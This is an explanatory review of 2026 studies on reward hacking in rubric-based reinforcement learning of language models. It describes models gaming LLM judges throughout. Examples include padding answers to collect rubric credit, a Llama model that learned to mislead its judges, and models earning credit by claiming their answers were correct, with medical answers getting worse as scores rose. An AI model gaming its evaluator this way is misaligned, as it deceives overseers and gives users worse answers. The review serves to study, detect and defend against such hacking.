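Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, give a clear example of a model learning to please its evaluator. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 updates, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about twenty times as much, graded the model's answers to 1,000 hard HealthBench prompts. Both graders' scores rose for about 240 updates. The score from Claude then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%.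 In a similar run on science questions, the score from Claude fell 22 points from its peak.

The size of the gap between the two scores is weak evidence, since one judge may just be stricter. A judge that always marks 10 points too low shifts its whole curve down, but this can't make the curve fall while the other rises. An outside judge can produce that pattern if its errors depend on the outputs. For example, if it marks long answers too low, its scores will fall as the answers grow longer, even if they are no worse. It therefore helps to check which criteria the judges disagree on.

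### Counting false gains

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no influence on training, then graded the answers on every criterion in the same rubrics.

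Every 25 updates, they looked at the criteria that the training judge marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all new credits

Suppose the training judge newly credits a bus report with comparing running costs (weight 3), covering winter range (weight 2) and giving a timetable for the depots (weight 1). All three panel members reject the credit for winter range, and two reject the credit for the timetable. Only unanimous rejections count, so the rate is 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33.

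| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate is a share, so it can rise because the model makes more false gains or because it makes fewer real ones. Both may have happened here. In medicine with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 updates and then stopped improving, while the training judge's score continued to rise. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern, so using a more capable model does not prevent the problem.

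Another check was to score the medical model on HealthBench, whose rubrics were not used in training, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. When the model was trained with the weak judge, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by update 200, then fell to 0.277. When it was trained with the strong judge, its score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

### What the panel can miss

The count is conservative because it includes a false credit only when every panel member recognises it. If each of the three members independently recognised 80% of false credits, all three would recognise the same one only 51% of the time. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore call their rates lower bounds.

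That is true only if the panel is right when it rejects a credit. To check this, the paper compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per field, using the F1 score averaged over passes and fails. The panel's unanimous verdict scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. But gpt-oss-120b, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 and 80.1, so the expert labels give no reason to trust the panel over it when the two disagree. Some of the 15% to 28% may be panel mistakes or ambiguous criteria. The rise under GPT-4o-mini is better evidence, because a constant rate of panel mistakes would not produce a trend. GPT-4o-mini also agreed less with the experts, scoring 76.3 and 74.5.

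The panel's members may also share errors with each other and with the training judge, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. *Expert-Guided Rubrics* treats its two outside judges' disagreement on about 12% of items as a sign that they score independently. This doesn't follow, since Kohli's nine judges disagreed more often than that and still shared many errors.

If the outside judges make the same mistakes as the training judge, the curves may never separate. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges on labels from gpt-oss-120b, used them to train other models, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results. The curves separated as expected when the small judges scored without reasoning first, but when those judges reasoned first, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too. One 8-billion-parameter Llama model even won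 about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, judged by GPT-4.1, which had no part in training. The researchers read the outputs and found that the model had learned to mislead the judges instead of writing well.

It is therefore safer if some outside evaluators work differently from the training judge. People can read a sample of outputs, and an audit such as ClaimProbe can check a report's claims against its sources.

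### What judges wrongly accept

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from their four runs and sorted them into three kinds of error. The last column gives invented examples for the bus report.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion with several requirements | 36.0% | "Compares purchase and running costs" passes with purchase costs only |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | "Explains why range falls in winter" passes because the report recommends heated depots |
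| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | "Gives the range at −10°C" passes because the report discusses winter |

In one case, a judge accepted several relevant examples when the criterion asked for at least three, each with an explanation. In another, it accepted a recommendation without the required reason. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Part of that similarity may come from the method, since one language model described every error and a smaller one sorted the descriptions.

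Requiring a judge to quote its evidence should make it less likely to give credit for something an answer doesn't state. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes models that earned credit by claiming that their answers were correct. When a judge regraded the answers and had to quote supporting text for each content criterion it passed, the scores fell. Under the original grading, one model received full marks on all eight answers in 41.2% of groups, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from the rubric in those groups.

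### A signal from the model's own probabilities

Grading every criterion with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no outside judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write ten answers to each question, and calculate how probable the same model finds those answers with and without the rubric in view. They call the difference the self-internalization gap:

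gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the average token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.3 without it, the gap is ln 0.3 − ln 0.5 = −0.51. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.4, the gap shrinks to −0.22. A gap near zero means the model already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric.

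In all four runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking in the middle of training, within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score gave no reason to stop training. Longer answers don't explain this, because answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped shrinking.

The measure works because the model's answers satisfy the rubric much better when it can see the rubric. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when it could see the rubric, about twice the best score that training with the weak judge achieved when the model couldn't see it. But the gap only measures how closely the model follows the rubric, so it can't detect omissions in the rubric.

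### A better judge cannot complete the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for that by having the panel compare the original medical model with the one trained by the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of 500 prompts. Without it, the same three judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. They also rated both models from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
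|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewards an answer for including something, such as a fact or a warning to see a doctor, and less than 9% penalises errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. Answers that met more of the criteria for including something didn't have a higher share of false claims, so the extra errors seem to come mostly from making more claims.

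The comparison without the rubric was not neutral either, because its instructions favoured the original model's shorter answers. They asked the judges to rate conciseness, count false claims and prefer a short accurate answer to a long one with several mistakes, which is a reasonable standard. No people compared the two models. On HealthBench, which gives more of its weight to penalties for unwanted content, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

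*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in medicine with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training raised the model's score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria from physicians about whether an answer gets the important decision right. Two judges without a rubric also preferred the untrained model in medicine. They disagreed in science, and both preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model.

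| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, a developer with only one of these outside judges could have reached either conclusion.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up points for separate criteria, which lets a model make up for a missed decision with easier points. In a test on the untrained model's answers, naming one more relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. The paper's proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all its criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. Suppose the bus report earned credit for costs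 only if it gave a sourced price, running costs and the buses' expected lifetime. A report with a false price would then lose all of that credit.

ProRubric raised the score on the question-specific criteria from 32.1 to 35.0 and the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, which is still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

### Changing the criteria during training

Yang and colleagues' Rubric Dropout randomly leaves out some of the criteria, usually 30% to 50%, at each update. It scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are still comparable. A superficial trick, such as opening every answer with a neat summary, no longer earns the model credit every time.

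Suppose one answer leads its group on a single criterion with weight 4, and another leads on four criteria with weight 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points, but the single-criterion lead disappears half the time and the broader lead one time in sixteen. Dropout therefore makes the reward for narrow advantages less steady. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

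The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores. "Late" means the average over updates 400 to 600.

| Model and field | Best score, no dropout | Late score, no dropout | Late score, about half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
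| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In every row, stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given a better model than training longer with dropout. But finding that point requires an outside judge during training, while dropout requires no extra judging.

Most of these results come from single training runs. A second run of the 4-billion-parameter medical model with dropout scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, which eliminates its gain. The largest model's 7-point gain in science is more convincing.

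Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, so a trick can keep earning credit after one criterion disappears. With a 50% dropout rate, two copies of a criterion both disappear only 25% of the time. Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, so both copies disappear 50% of the time. It improved late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8-point gain is relative to the weaker of the two medical runs just mentioned.

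### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find a rubric's gaps before the model does. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats these steps for up to seven rounds:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task.
2. A judge checks whether the answer gets full marks.
3. Another judge, which doesn't see the rubric, checks whether the fault is real and serious.
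4. A repair model revises the rubric.
5. The revision stands if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria.

In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, and the revised one also checks the location. For the bus report, an attack might be a detailed comparison of running costs that uses an invented price. The repair would add the correct price to the criterion.

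RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. The rubrics hardly got longer. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults instead of writing actual bad answers.

Models trained on these rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models. They also had the highest average scores on the hard HealthBench prompts, although they were trained on general user requests. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, since they didn't track an outside score during training. GPT-4.1-mini scored the outputs in training and GPT-4.1 scored them in the tests, and these related models may favor the same kinds of answers. The method also depends on the judges' factual accuracy. If the judge that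 checks for faults gets a bus price wrong, the repair could add the wrong price to the rubric.

*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) instead adjusts the reward by balancing the dimensions within a rubric, and reports less reward hacking on chat, science and medical tasks.

### Finding when it starts

To test whether a detector can find the start of reward hacking, researchers need runs where they know when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created such runs by giving a judge a known bias. The model earned the judge's ordinary score, plus a bonus of 0.5 if its answer had a certain feature, such as particular words, a friendly closing or praise for itself. They dated the start of hacking to when the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the feature had become common in high-scoring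 answers.

Hacking appeared in six of eight runs, starting between updates 68 and 478. It started sooner when the exploited feature had often accompanied good answers early in training. Hacking through friendly closings began after 68 updates, while hacking through self-praise took more than 450.

The detector is an agent that reads the training logs, which contain the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, looks for a habit that has spread, and narrows down when the habit took hold. Its best version missed the reference date by 20 updates on average and cost about 5 cents per run. General coding agents given the same logs missed it by 33 to 70 updates. A simpler monitor, which examined sampled points in training one at a time, found no hacking in three of the six runs.

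Hacking occurred in all six test runs, so the comparison doesn't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm. Each bias also rewarded a habit that is visible in the text, such as repeating a phrase. A model that learned to fill bus reports with plausible but unsupported prices would be harder to catch this way.
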